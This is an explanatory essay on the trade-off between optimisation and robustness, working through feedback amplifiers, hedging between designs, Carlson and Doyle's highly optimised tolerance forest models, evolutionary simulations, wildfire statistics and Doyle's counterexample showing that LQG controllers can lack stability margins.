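# Robustness versus optimisation in organisms and machines: why optimised systems can fail when conditions change

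## What do optimisation and robustness mean, and why might they conflict?

A system is robust if a specified property persists under a specified set of changes. For example, a bridge may still carry traffic after a cable snaps, and a body may hold its temperature through a cold night. Optimising a system means choosing the design that scores best on a specified measure under specified conditions. Engineers can do this by calculation and computers by training, and on some accounts natural selection does it to organisms. Engineers and biologists have long suspected that more optimisation means less robustness. Mathematicians have proved versions of this for some kinds of system, and experimenters have found it in some organisms but not in others. A good part of the remaining disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

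### Performance, efficiency and margin

Performance is how well a system does its task under stated conditions. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the same definition from an international standard for AI systems, and its examples show that the definition is of little use until someone picks a metric. A filter that selects safe videos for children should reject some harmless ones, because letting a harmful one through is worse. A shop looking for thieves may prefer the opposite error and accept false alarms, so the best setting for the filter would be a poor one for the shop.

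Efficiency is performance per unit of resource spent, so a change that improves performance can reduce efficiency. For example, a cell that makes more repair proteins can repair more damage, but it uses resources to make each one. In *Evolutionary Tradeoffs between Economy and Effectiveness in Biological Homeostasis Systems*, Szekely, Sheftel and colleagues (2013) treat this as a search for the best compromises, which economists call Pareto-optimal. In these designs, no change can improve one task without worsening the other. A cell with the most effective repair and a cell that uses the fewest resources for repair could therefore both count as optimised.

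Every design also depends on assumptions about its surroundings and its parts. The assumed values are the nominal conditions, and the margin is how far a quantity can move from its nominal value before the system fails. Meyer illustrates this with a coffee cup in *On the Complexity of Engineered Systems*. The cup survives 300 drops of one centimetre each, but breaks if it is dropped once from three metres, the same total distance. Its margin lies somewhere between one centimetre and three metres, and averaging over the small drops would not reveal where. Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a small or unplanned change, so a system with thin margins is brittle even if it works very well inside them.

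### Robust in what respect, and to what?

The most useful definition of robustness is that property X of system Y persists under changes Z. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) require anyone who uses the word to specify the system, the property, the set of disturbances and some measure of how much the property may change. Without X and Z, they write, calling a whole system robust can only mean that it handles its trade-offs well.

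Other fields have reached similar definitions. In *Robustness*, the physicist Annick Lesne (2008) surveys physics and biology and finds agreement on little except the need to specify which feature is robust and to which disturbances. Lesne also distinguishes changes in a system from changes in its surroundings, and brief disturbances from permanent ones. For machine learning, Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, add a tolerance, which is how much change in the feature users will accept. A program that helps doctors decide on treatment needs a tighter tolerance than one that spots emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

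Calling a design "robust" is ambiguous unless we say which property should stay steady. For example, Shimoyama, Oyama and Fujii optimised a wing section for an aeroplane meant to fly on Mars. Reducing the camber, the curve of the wing's centre line, made the ratio of lift to drag more robust. Steadying the pitching moment, the tendency of the wing to tip its nose up or down, required a different change, more curvature near the shock wave.

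Leaving out Z causes a more practical problem. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, but Tamponi and colleagues complain that the Act gives providers no parameters, metrics or thresholds. The only European standard on the subject when they wrote describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no physical system can do. A company that has to demonstrate robustness must therefore choose the circumstances itself, and could choose easy ones.

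Robustness is also not always good. In *Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast*, Trivellin, Rugbjerg and Olsson (2023) scored yeast strains by how little their behaviour varied across growth conditions. They warn that a strain that performs consistently badly gets a high score, so robustness scores need to be read alongside performance.

### Feedback and training

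Feedback is the older of two methods, recurring throughout the subject, for getting performance out of unreliable or poorly understood material. A feedback system measures its output, compares it with a target and uses the difference to correct itself, as a thermostat does with a heater.

Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, explains it through the amplifier that Harold Black invented at Bell Labs in 1927. Long-distance telephone lines needed amplifiers, and the vacuum tubes inside them drifted so much that somebody had to readjust them every hour. Call the tube's own amplification A. Black subtracted a fraction β of the output from the input, so that output = A × (input − β × output). Solving for the output gives

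output = input × A / (1 + Aβ).

When Aβ is much larger than 1, this is very nearly input × 1/β, which doesn't depend on A. Two resistors, R₁ and R₂, set β, and the amplification is about 1 + R₂/R₁. If R₂ is ten times R₁, the amplification is about 11. Halving A from 200,000 to 100,000 then changes the amplification by less than one part in ten thousand, while doubling R₂ raises it to about 21.

So the amplifier's output is robust to changes in the tube and sensitive to changes in the resistors. This works well because precise resistors are easy to make, unlike precise high-gain tubes, and the sensitivity to the resistors is needed to set the amplification. Khammash finds the same pattern in a gene whose protein represses its own production. A 10% change in the production rate changes the protein level by 10% without feedback, but by only about 2% with it. However, the feedback also makes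 the protein level depend strongly on how many copies of the protein must join together before they can block the gene, a number that chemistry holds nearly constant from cell to cell. Both designs work because somebody, or some process, has distinguished the parts that vary from the parts that stay nearly constant. The feedback gives no protection if the parts treated as constant turn out to vary.

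Engineers use training to build a system when they cannot write down the rule it should follow. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts the numbers to reduce that error. Developers then test the model on held-back examples. Training is optimisation in the sense above, with error as the measure and the conditions found in the examples as the nominal conditions. The held-back examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a good test score is evidence that the model performs well under nominal conditions. It gives little evidence of how the model will perform under distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the model meets in use.

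### Two designs and two environments

The conflict itself fits in a small table of invented numbers.

| | Usual environment | Other environment |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 100 | 0 |
| Design B | 80 | 70 |

Anyone who optimises for the usual environment picks A. If the other environment occurs a fraction p of the time, design A averages 100(1 − p) and design B averages 80(1 − p) + 70p, which is 80 − 10p. A has the higher average when 100 − 100p > 80 − 10p, which means p is less than 2/9, or about 22%. At p = 10% the averages are 90 for A and 79 for B; at 30% they are 70 and 77. Choosing B is hedging, which means giving up some performance in the likely case to limit the loss in others.

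The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed a general version of this sum as a measure of robustness, and *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks* adopts it. In simplified notation it is R = ∫ ψ(z) ζ(z) dz, where ψ(z) is the probability of a change z and ζ(z) is how well the system performs under it. This is an odd definition of robustness, because at p = 10% it ranks A as the more robust design, although A collapses completely whenever the environment switches. High scores in the common case can outweigh the failures in an average. Lesne instead measures how widely the outcomes spread, and by that measure B is more robust at any p between 0 and 1. Combining the two measures requires deciding how much average performance to give up for how much steadiness, and a lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course points out that mathematics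 can't settle that choice.

All of this requires knowing p, which is often unknown. When engineers can list the possible conditions but cannot assign probabilities to them, they can use *robust optimisation*, which means choosing the design whose worst result is best. Here that is B, with a worst score of 70 against 0. *Stem cell biomanufacturing under uncertainty* applies this approach to a reactor for growing red blood cells, because the reactor's designers had no probability distribution for most of the quantities involved.

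Another approach, info-gap theory, measures how wrong the estimates can be before a design falls short of the result the user needs. *Cost-effective surveillance of invasive species using info-gap theory* applies it to a pest-monitoring programme with an estimated cost of AU$11,143. If the budget is exactly that, the plan has zero robustness, since any error in the wrong direction makes it fail. A larger budget lets the plan absorb larger errors. In the table, a user who needs 60 points can choose B without knowing p, but one who needs 90 must choose A and may still fall short.

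But these methods still require someone to list the environments in the table's columns. In a third environment that nobody thought of, A might score 50 and B 0. Nobody would have assigned that environment a probability or included it in a worst-case search, and a careful user who hedged with B would do worse than one who gambled on A. The 2/9 threshold is exact for the listed environments, but it doesn't account for any others.

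### How an optimised system can go wrong

The environment may change, as in the table. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that matched certified specialists at grading retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because the clinics' lighting was poorer than ideal.

An optimised system can also fail in an unchanged environment if the designer's model of the system was wrong. An engineer in the 1920s who planned a telephone line around the rated amplification of its tubes would have got a bad line even in ordinary weather, because the tubes' real amplification differed from the rating. A changed environment and a wrong model look alike in the calculation, since in both cases the real values differ from the nominal ones. Better measurement of the parts can correct a wrong model, but it won't protect the line against later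 changes in the weather.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes a different sort of failure. It is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The measure stood in for what people wanted, and optimisation weakens the link between them. Freiesleben and Grote describe something close to this in a model that estimates the risk that loan applicants will default. The model treats social groups fairly at first, but after some months better-off applicants have learned to game it, and marginalised groups pay higher interest rates. Freiesleben and Grote count this as a failure of robustness, which is understandable because the applicants' behaviour did change. Still, Goodhart's law is worth separating from the trade-off between optimisation and robustness, which concerns changed environments and mistaken models.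 Wider margins and a longer list of environments help with those problems but not with a wrong target, because a system that pursues a bad measure robustly keeps producing the wrong thing whatever the conditions.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that optimisation always reduces robustness. The plant biologist Olivier Hamant comes close to it in *Debunking the idea of biological optimisation* (2024), writing that "high robustness is incompatible with high efficiency" and offering as evidence that plants waste more than 98% of the solar energy that reaches them. The figure shows that plants are not built to capture as much light as possible, but the claim also needs evidence of what a plant would lose by capturing more. Efficiency is also only one thing to optimise, and a plant that wastes light may be optimal for surviving many bad seasons.

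Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, give analytical and numerical evidence that networks with linear dynamics, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes, cannot have both the best robustness and the best performance. The evidence for other systems is more mixed. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation* reports a search through models of five small biological circuits for conflicts between robustness to one chemical parameter and robustness to another. Such a conflict appeared when a protein represses its own production, but not when it promotes its own production.

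Among these, the yeast experiment is the most direct test of the strong claim. Trivellin and colleagues grew 24 strains under 29 conditions that imitate those in ethanol production from plant waste. For biomass yield, ethanol yield and final cell mass, strains that performed better on average were less robust, with correlations between −0.6 and −0.8. For growth rate, however, faster strains were more robust, and for the delay before growth begins, performance and robustness were not significantly related. Better performance therefore does not always come with lower robustness, at least in unmodified yeast.

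Defenders of the strong claim can fairly reply that a trade-off appears only once a design can no longer improve in both environments at once. If the table included a design C that scored 60 in the usual environment and 40 in the other, replacing C with B would improve both scores, so comparing the two would not reveal a trade-off. Kitano (2010), in *Violations of robustness trade-offs*, likewise argues that the trade-offs may hold only when a system is sufficiently optimised. Perhaps the fast, steady yeasts are better than their rivals and have not yet reached the limit. But the same reply can be made to every counterexample, so the strong claim is very hard to test unless someone can establish independently how close a system is to its limit.

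A negative correlation does not prove the strong claim either. In *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, Frank (2007) uses a mathematical model to show that robustness can itself lower performance. Once an organism has a good buffer against disturbance, flaws in the trait it protects matter less to survival. Selection on that trait weakens, and the trait often settles into a form that uses fewer resources but performs worse. An observer would then find robust organisms with mediocre parts, even though no optimiser had traded performance for robustness.

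The weak claim is that optimisation reduces robustness to changes left out of the calculation, though it can produce robustness to changes that were included. For example, with p at 30%, the optimiser picks B. Alderson and Doyle describe advanced technologies and organisms in these terms, as "robust yet fragile", able to withstand even large changes of some kinds but extremely fragile to novel ones. Spare capacity, thicker walls and redundant parts all use resources, and a calculation that omits a hazard assigns no value to protection against it, so optimisation removes that protection.

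Even the weak claim is empirical. An optimisation that omits an environment neither rewards nor penalises performance there, so the winning design may happen to do well in it. Optimising reduces robustness when protection against the omitted change would worsen performance under nominal conditions, and finding out how often that happens requires studying actual bridges, bacteria and neural networks. A test must expose both an optimised system and a less optimised one to the same change, which the designers or the training data must not have included.

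## How does designing for expected hazards create weakness to unexpected ones?

Between 1999 and 2002 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle developed a theory of how protecting a system against expected hazards can expose it to unexpected ones. They called it highly optimised tolerance, where tolerance means performing well despite hazards. They argued that optimising a system for tolerance makes it "robust yet fragile" in the sense already described, and sensitive to small flaws in its design as well as to unplanned changes. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002) they claim that this combination is an inevitable feature of complex systems, not an accident of evolution or engineering. The theory rests on models small enough to check by hand, so we can see what "unexpected" means in each.

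### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, imagine a forest on a square grid. Each site either holds a tree or stands empty, and a single spark lands somewhere. If it hits an empty site, nothing burns. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads to every tree connected to that one through a chain of neighbours. The yield is the fraction of sites that still hold trees afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land:

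yield = density of trees − expected loss.

For example, suppose a forest has ten rows of ten sites and a spark is equally likely to land on any of them. If the owner plants every site, any spark burns everything and the yield is 0. If the owner leaves the sixth row empty, 90 trees remain, in blocks of 50 and 40. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.41, so the yield is 0.90 − 0.41 = 0.49. Emptying the sixth column as well leaves only 81 trees, but they are in four blocks and the yield rises to 0.64.

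An owner who plants at random does much worse. At low densities the trees stand in small groups and few burn. But once trees fill about 59% of a large grid, which physicists call the critical density, one connected group stretches from side to side. Above that density, extra trees mostly make fires larger, and the yield falls towards zero as the forest fills.

Carlson and Doyle's own forest had 32 rows of 32 sites, with sparks common near one corner and rarer farther from it. They optimised it in two ways. The first was to fill the grid except for straight firebreaks and search for the best number and position of breaks. The second was to start with an empty grid and add one tree at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield. The second method tries only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, yet it produced yields above 0.9, at densities far beyond the critical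 one. The trees ended up in compact blocks with empty barriers between them. A companion letter, *Highly Optimized Tolerance: Robustness and Design in Complex Systems* (2000), varies how many candidate sites the planter compares before placing each tree. Even a little comparison produced structured forests of this kind.

The optimised forest has many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) derive the exact best block size for a version of the model without a grid. A larger block loses more trees when a spark hits it, but needs less firebreak per tree. The best block area balances these two effects and is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local frequency of sparks. A place with a thousandth as many sparks should therefore have blocks with a hundred times the area.

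This is why the optimised forest has mostly small fires and a few enormous ones. The sizes roughly follow a power law, meaning that the number of fires above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. Very large events are much more common under a power law than under a bell curve. In Carlson and Doyle's main example, the sparks followed the tail of a bell curve, so the power law came from the placement of the firebreaks. An owner who maximises average yield accepts the enormous fires in exchange for more trees where sparks are rare.

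### When the sparks move or a firebreak has a gap

Carlson and Doyle then consider a forest optimised for one pattern of sparks but exposed to sparks that fall evenly everywhere. Larger fires become more frequent than smaller ones, because the big, thinly protected blocks now receive sparks in proportion to their size. In a randomly planted forest, the distribution of fire sizes doesn't depend on where the sparks fall, because no part of the forest has special protection.

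A flaw in a firebreak can do as much damage. Suppose a single tree grows in the empty row of the 100-site forest. All 91 trees now form one connected group, so the expected loss is 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.83, and the yield drops from 0.49 to 0.08. In a random forest, one more tree would hardly matter. Alderson and Doyle argue that many past network failures arose in this way, as side effects of mechanisms that promised great benefits, including robustness. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, a 2013 review, gives a biological parallel. An organism's regulation can make it very robust to changes in its environment, but the organism may easily die if a microbe or toxin damages the regulation itself.

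Owners can protect against these failures too. Carlson and Doyle point out that a designer can allow for flaws or for several sparks at once by giving up some yield, and that engineers commonly aim for less than the maximum yield for this reason.

However, the forest results mainly show that an optimised forest is more sensitive than a random one. An optimised forest whose very high yield falls may still keep more trees than a random forest had to begin with, in which case the owner was right to optimise. Whether optimisation was a mistake depends on how a less optimised design performs after the same change.

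### Dividing protection between two hazards

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, make this comparison easy with a more abstract version of the theory. They leave out the grid and consider a designer who divides limited resources among several hazards to minimise the expected loss. Each hazard has a probability, and the loss it causes shrinks as the designer devotes more resources to protecting against it.

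Suppose there are two hazards, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and one unit of protection to divide between them. A hazard that receives an amount r of protection causes a loss of 1/r. The designer therefore wants to minimise

0.99/r₁ + 0.01/r₂, with r₁ + r₂ = 1.

Moving a small amount of protection from the common hazard to the rare one raises the expected loss from the common hazard at a rate of 0.99/r₁² and lowers the expected loss from the rare one at a rate of 0.01/r₂². These rates are equal at the optimum, so each hazard's share of protection is proportional to the square root of its probability. The square roots are 0.995 and 0.1, which give shares of 0.909 and 0.091. The common hazard then causes a loss of 1.10 and the rare one a loss of 10.95, and the expected loss is 1.20. With an equal split, the loss would be 2 whichever hazard occurred.

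The optimal design gives the rare hazard about nine times as much protection as its probability alone would justify, but when the rare hazard occurs, it still does ten times as much damage as the common one. The table shows the average loss if the rare hazard is more frequent than the designer thought, along with the lowest average loss possible for a designer who knew the true frequency.

| True share of the rare hazard | Design optimised for 1% | Equal split | Best possible |
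|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.20 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 5% | 1.59 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 10% | 2.09 | 2 | 1.60 |
| 20% | 3.07 | 2 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 6.03 | 2 | 2.00 |

The optimised design becomes the worse of the two once the rare hazard makes up more than about 9.1% of events, the same share of protection that the designer gave it. If q is the rare hazard's true share of events, the optimised design's average loss is (1 − q)/0.909 + q/0.091, and both terms equal 1 when q is 0.091.

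The arithmetic therefore supports the weak claim, that optimisation reduces robustness to changes left out of the calculation. But a designer who estimated 1% when the true figure was 5% still did better by optimising. The estimate has to be wrong by a factor of nine before the equal split does better.

As with the unlisted environment in the previous section, neither the equal split nor the other design protects against a third hazard that nobody listed. The loss, 1/r, grows without limit as r approaches zero.

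An immune system also cannot prepare equally for every infection. Stromberg and Carlson built a model in which it adapts to the infections the body has already encountered. In their model, this adaptation causes immunity to decline with age, even though no particular immune cells deteriorate.

### Forests that evolve

Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, asked whether mutation and selection would produce the same sort of structure without a designer who knows how likely each hazard is. They treated each forest, a grid of 16 by 16 sites, as an organism and started with 1,000 random grids. In every generation each grid left two offspring, and on average one site changed in one of the two. Any grid whose yield fell below 0.4 died, and the least fit of the rest died until 1,000 remained.

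Half the grids were "hares", whose fitness depended on the one spark that fell in that generation. The other half were "tortoises", whose fitness was the average over every spark that could fall, weighted by its probability. Both evolved compact blocks and sharp barriers, much like the forests that Carlson and Doyle had optimised deliberately. In the corner where sparks were rare, the tortoises kept a barrier but the hares lost theirs, because a barrier there uses up sites and almost never prevents enough damage within a generation to make up for them.

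Zhou and colleagues reserved places for the 50 best grids of each type, so that neither could disappear. The hares usually had higher fitness, and for long stretches they held nearly all of the other places. When a spark landed in the corner where sparks were rare, the hares' yields fell below 0.4 and their numbers dropped to 50. The tortoises then filled the empty places until the hares outcompeted them again. Without the reserved places, one type took over within about ten generations. A population of tortoises then survived indefinitely, while a population of hares eventually died out.

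In another variant, grids could migrate between habitats. Those in a habitat with evenly spread sparks became generalists, with a roughly regular grid of barriers, and almost never suffered a large extinction. Where sparks were concentrated, specialists outcompeted generalists until a rare spark killed the specialists. Migrant generalists then moved in and gradually evolved into specialists themselves.

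Selection optimised the hares for recent experience and the tortoises for the full range of sparks. The spark probabilities never changed, so the spark that killed the hares had been possible from the beginning. The tortoises became robust because they were selected on a better measure, which is evidence against the strong claim that optimisation always reduces robustness.

One objection is that no real organism's fitness depends on disasters that haven't happened yet. Zhou and colleagues partly answer this with another variant, in which they replaced the tortoises with grids that mutated slowly but whose fitness was measured in the same way as the hares'. The results were similar, presumably because slow mutation preserves barriers from one rare spark to the next.

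Zhou and colleagues suggest that the same thing may have happened on Earth. Large meteor impacts became rare, which allowed fragile specialists to spread over the surface, while microbes deep underground remained largely protected. This is speculation, and they call their model a severe abstraction of biology. Experiments on real populations in constant environments are a better test of whether specialisation causes this fragility.

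*A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) used three computer models of cell division in particular organisms and measured how sensitive each was to changes in its parts. The fragile mechanisms included targets of cancer treatments then in trials. But a network can have both sensitive and insensitive parts without being optimised, so attributing the pattern to optimisation would also require comparison with a less optimised network.

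### The rival explanation of power laws

Physicists already had another explanation for power laws, self-organised criticality, in which a system's ordinary dynamics carry it to a critical point and hold it there without design or selection. In a forest, this point would be the density at which randomly placed trees first connect from one side to the other. Connected groups of trees then come in every size, and so do fires. The two theories predict different forests. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) describes the self-organised forest as homogeneous and the optimised one as having very unevenly distributed firebreaks. Zhou and colleagues found that grids started at the critical point evolved away from it. For evolution to settle there, offspring would have had to inherit only the density of trees, with the positions reshuffled every time.

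Records of real fires favour the optimised model. The resource version of that model predicts that fires above a given size become about 3.2 times rarer for each tenfold increase in size, while the self-organised forest model predicts that they become only about 1.4 times rarer. *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (Moritz, Morais and colleagues, 2005) compared both predictions with four sets of records, including 4,284 fires on land run by the US Fish and Wildlife Service and 298 in the Australian Capital Territory. The optimised model's prediction fitted all four sets well, apart from cut-offs at the smallest and largest sizes.

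But this doesn't show that anything optimised the forests. Moritz and colleagues say that no known process selects between whole ecosystems, and their detailed fire simulator reproduced the pattern without any explicit optimisation. The grid model also fits the records badly. In Newman and colleagues' exact solution, fires become about 32 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, which is much too steep a decline. The records are therefore better evidence against the self-organised forest model than for optimisation. Carlson and Doyle call power laws the least consequential feature of their theory, and its claims about fragility don't depend on them.

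### A designer who dislikes disasters

Newman and colleagues have another objection to maximising average yield, which applies even if every firebreak is perfect and the sparks never change. Maximising the average treats one fire that destroys the whole forest as no worse than ten fires that each destroy a tenth of it. They compare this to a gambler who maximises the expected return on every bet and is certain to go bankrupt eventually. Most owners would give up some average yield to avoid losing everything.

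They therefore replaced yield with a measure of satisfaction, u = (1 − s)^α / α, where s is the fraction of the forest that burns. Setting α to 1 gives Carlson and Doyle's original problem, and lower values represent a stronger aversion to large losses. With α = −1, for example, satisfaction is −1.1 after a fire that burns a tenth of the forest, −2 after one that burns half and −10 after one that burns nine-tenths. It falls without limit as the loss approaches the whole forest, so the designer will sacrifice a great deal to make that outcome unlikely.

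Avoiding disasters reduced the average yield only slightly. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the forest optimised for yield alone had an average yield of 0.904. The average was 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5, a reduction of less than 2%. Very large fires became far rarer, and the risk of losing the whole forest disappeared. Newman and colleagues caution that the loss could be larger in other models.

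They also conjecture that their design would cope better with flaws and with changes in the sparks. Its largest blocks are smaller, so a gap in a firebreak joins smaller blocks together, and a spark in an unusual place burns less. They did not test this, but the two-hazard calculation offers a simple check. Suppose the designer minimises the expected square of the loss, which gives large losses extra weight. The shares of protection become 0.822 for the common hazard and 0.178 for the rare one. The loss from the rare hazard falls from 10.95 to 5.63, while the expected loss rises only from 1.20 to 1.26. The rare hazard can now make up almost 18% of events before an equal split does better, up from 9%. In this example, giving large losses extra weight also protects against a wrong estimate of their frequency, and it raises the expected loss far less than an equal split would. Robust optimisation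 would choose the equal split because its worst loss is smallest.

How far this extends to unforeseen hazards depends on whether one form of protection works against many of them. A firebreak stops a fire whatever started it, so smaller blocks also limit the damage from causes the owner never considered. In the two-hazard sum, each share of protection works against only one hazard, so a cautious designer leaves a third, unlisted hazard as unprotected as a reckless designer would.

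## Why can an optimal controller fail when its model is slightly wrong?

A controller can fail even when nothing unexpected happens outside it, if the designer's model of the machine is a few per cent wrong. Control engineers learned this in the 1970s with linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, then the leading theory of optimal feedback. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, recount two early disappointments. In simulations of moderately rough seas, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft concluded that designs based on "pure" theory needed common-sense repairs. Then in 1978 John Doyle, who later developed highly optimised tolerance with Carlson, published an example with only two variables in which an optimal controller has almost no margin for error.

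### The regulator and the filter

LQG combines two older methods. The first is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. It uses a linear model of a machine and the machine's state, which is the set of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that determine what the machine will do next for given inputs. The designer assigns one weight to squared deviations from the target and another to squared control effort. The regulator is the rule that makes the weighted total as small as possible. It multiplies each state variable by a fixed number, adds the results and applies the negative of the sum as the control input.

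Sensors rarely measure every state variable, so the second method, the Kalman filter, estimates the state from noisy measurements. The filter runs the model alongside the machine, compares the predicted measurement with the real one, and corrects the estimate by a fixed multiple of the difference. If the model and the assumed noise are right, no other estimate has a smaller average squared error. LQG feeds this estimate to the regulator as if it were the true state, and no controller with the same measurements has a lower average cost. Each of these results assumes that the model is exactly right.

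Engineers use two margins to measure how wrong a controller's model can be before the system becomes unstable. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop's amplification can change, and the phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can take, in degrees of a cycle. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, quote military specifications that require such margins in aircraft to allow for modelling errors, wear, changes in the environment and mistakes in maintenance. An aircraft's gain is never constant, because the effect of a control surface changes with altitude and speed.

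LQR has generous margins because its feedback loop stays well away from instability. In Black's amplifier formula, the output grows without limit if Aβ equals −1, and the same value marks the edge of instability in other feedback loops. The amplification and lag round the loop vary with frequency, so engineers plot each frequency as a point on a plane, where distance from the origin gives the amplification and angle gives the lag. Kalman showed in 1964 that, for a regulator with one input, every point is at least 1 away from −1.

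A point on the negative axis must therefore be at −2 or beyond. Halving the gain moves it no closer to the origin than −1, and raising the gain moves it farther away. A point at distance 1 from the origin must be at least 60 degrees from −1, because at the closest allowed position it forms an equilateral triangle with −1 and the origin. So the gain can fall to half or rise without limit, or the lag can grow by 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle.

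With several actuators, the guarantee also requires the designer to penalise each actuator's effort separately. Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example in which penalising combinations of efforts can make the gain margins arbitrarily small.

These margins count against the strong claim that optimisation always reduces robustness. The LQR calculation does not include any error in the actuator's gain, yet the optimal design tolerates a very large one.

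### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle asked whether LQG has any guaranteed margins of this kind, and answered that it has none. His machine has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, one input u and one sensor:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

measurement = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ that pushes both variables at once, and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. Without control, both variables grow without limit. The designer minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q penalises deviations much more than control effort.

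The optimal regulator is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both estimates by d times the error in the predicted measurement, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). A designer who wants tight control chooses a large q, which makes f large. If the designer expects strong disturbances, they choose a large σ, which makes d large because the model's predictions are then less reliable than the sensor.

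Now suppose the actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. The filter's copy of the model still has a strength of 1. Stability requires

1 + (1 − m)df > 0,

so m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1, f and d are both 4.24, their product is 17.9, and an actuator 5.6% too strong makes the system unstable. Neither f nor d can be less than 4, so the limit is never more than 6.25% above the nominal strength, whatever q and σ the designer chooses.

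Doyle's second condition, d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0, limits how weak the actuator can be. The two conditions are necessary for stability but not sufficient. With q = σ = 1 they would allow m to fall to 0.875, but the full stability test gives a limit of 0.921. That test gives these ranges:

| q and σ | Lowest stable m | Highest stable m |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.924 | 1.0625 |
| 1 | 0.921 | 1.056 |
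| 100 | 0.938 | 1.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 1.0001 |

Pushing for performance shrinks the margin because an actuator error passes through both gains. If the actuator is too strong, the machine moves more than the controller's model predicts. The filter corrects its estimate as if a disturbance had caused the difference, which multiplies the error by d, and the regulator multiplies the result by f. A constant error in the actuator's push therefore comes back df times as large. At q = σ = 1, df is 17.9, so if the actuator is 5.6% too strong, the product of the two is 1 and the error sustains itself. Doyle remarked that engineers had often reduced the penalty on control effort or assumed more disturbance to make their designs less sensitive, but in his example these changes make the design more sensitive.

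If a second sensor measures x₂, no filter is needed, and the same regulator is stable whenever fm is greater than 2. With q = 1, it is stable for any m above 0.47, however large. The loss therefore comes from the fixed model inside the filter. Lehtomaki and colleagues prove that LQG would keep the regulator's margins if the filter's model changed whenever the machine did, but the models in real filters don't.

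### Skogestad's recalculation

Doyle chose his example to settle a question of principle, which leaves open how often such designs occur. Sigurd Skogestad, a chemical engineer who works on process control, discussed this question in an undated letter to Doyle. He wrote that LQG was in use almost everywhere in a repackaged form, yet people seldom mentioned the missing margins. He suggested that perhaps the problem had disappeared because engineers choose reasonable weights.

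For q = σ = 1, his numerical margins were 0.92 and 1.06, which agreed with the algebra. He said that even the best margins Doyle's set-up allows are totally unacceptable in practice. But he also found the set-up unusual, because one disturbance pushes both state variables at once. He redesigned the filter for a disturbance that enters only where the actuator acts, and then made this imaginary disturbance enormous.

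The stable ranges in the table come from Skogestad's letter, except the one for an assumed disturbance of 100. That range and the costs follow from the same equations. Each cost is the long-run average when the model is exactly right, q is 1 and the real disturbance is still Doyle's (σ = 1).

| Disturbance assumed in the filter's design | Stable range of m | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| On both variables, intensity 1 (Doyle's) | 0.92 to 1.06 | 401 |
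| At the actuator only, intensity 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 411 |
| At the actuator only, intensity 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 1,020 |
| At the actuator only, intensity 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.05 | about 240,000 |

At an intensity of a million million, the margins are almost those of the full regulator. The designer can therefore get an optimal controller with good margins for this machine from the same optimisation, by describing the disturbance differently. But that description is false, and the last column shows that a controller with a stable range of roughly 0.8 to 1.35 has two and a half times the optimum cost when nothing is wrong. This is hedging, as with design B in the opening table. It is worthwhile if the actuator might be 6% too strong, because the lower-cost design is then unstable and its cost has no limit.

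Skogestad also tried a PID controller, a much simpler device that responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. He used his standard tuning rules and did not optimise it for this machine. The PID controller was more robust to errors in gain than Doyle's LQG design, staying stable for any m above 0.33. Its phase margin was 46 degrees, against 9 degrees for Doyle's design. However, it was less robust to delay. An extra 0.077 seconds makes the PID loop unstable, compared with 0.132 seconds for the LQG design, because the PID controller works at frequencies almost nine times as high and a given delay takes up more of each cycle. The letter doesn't report the PID controller's average cost under Doyle's noise.

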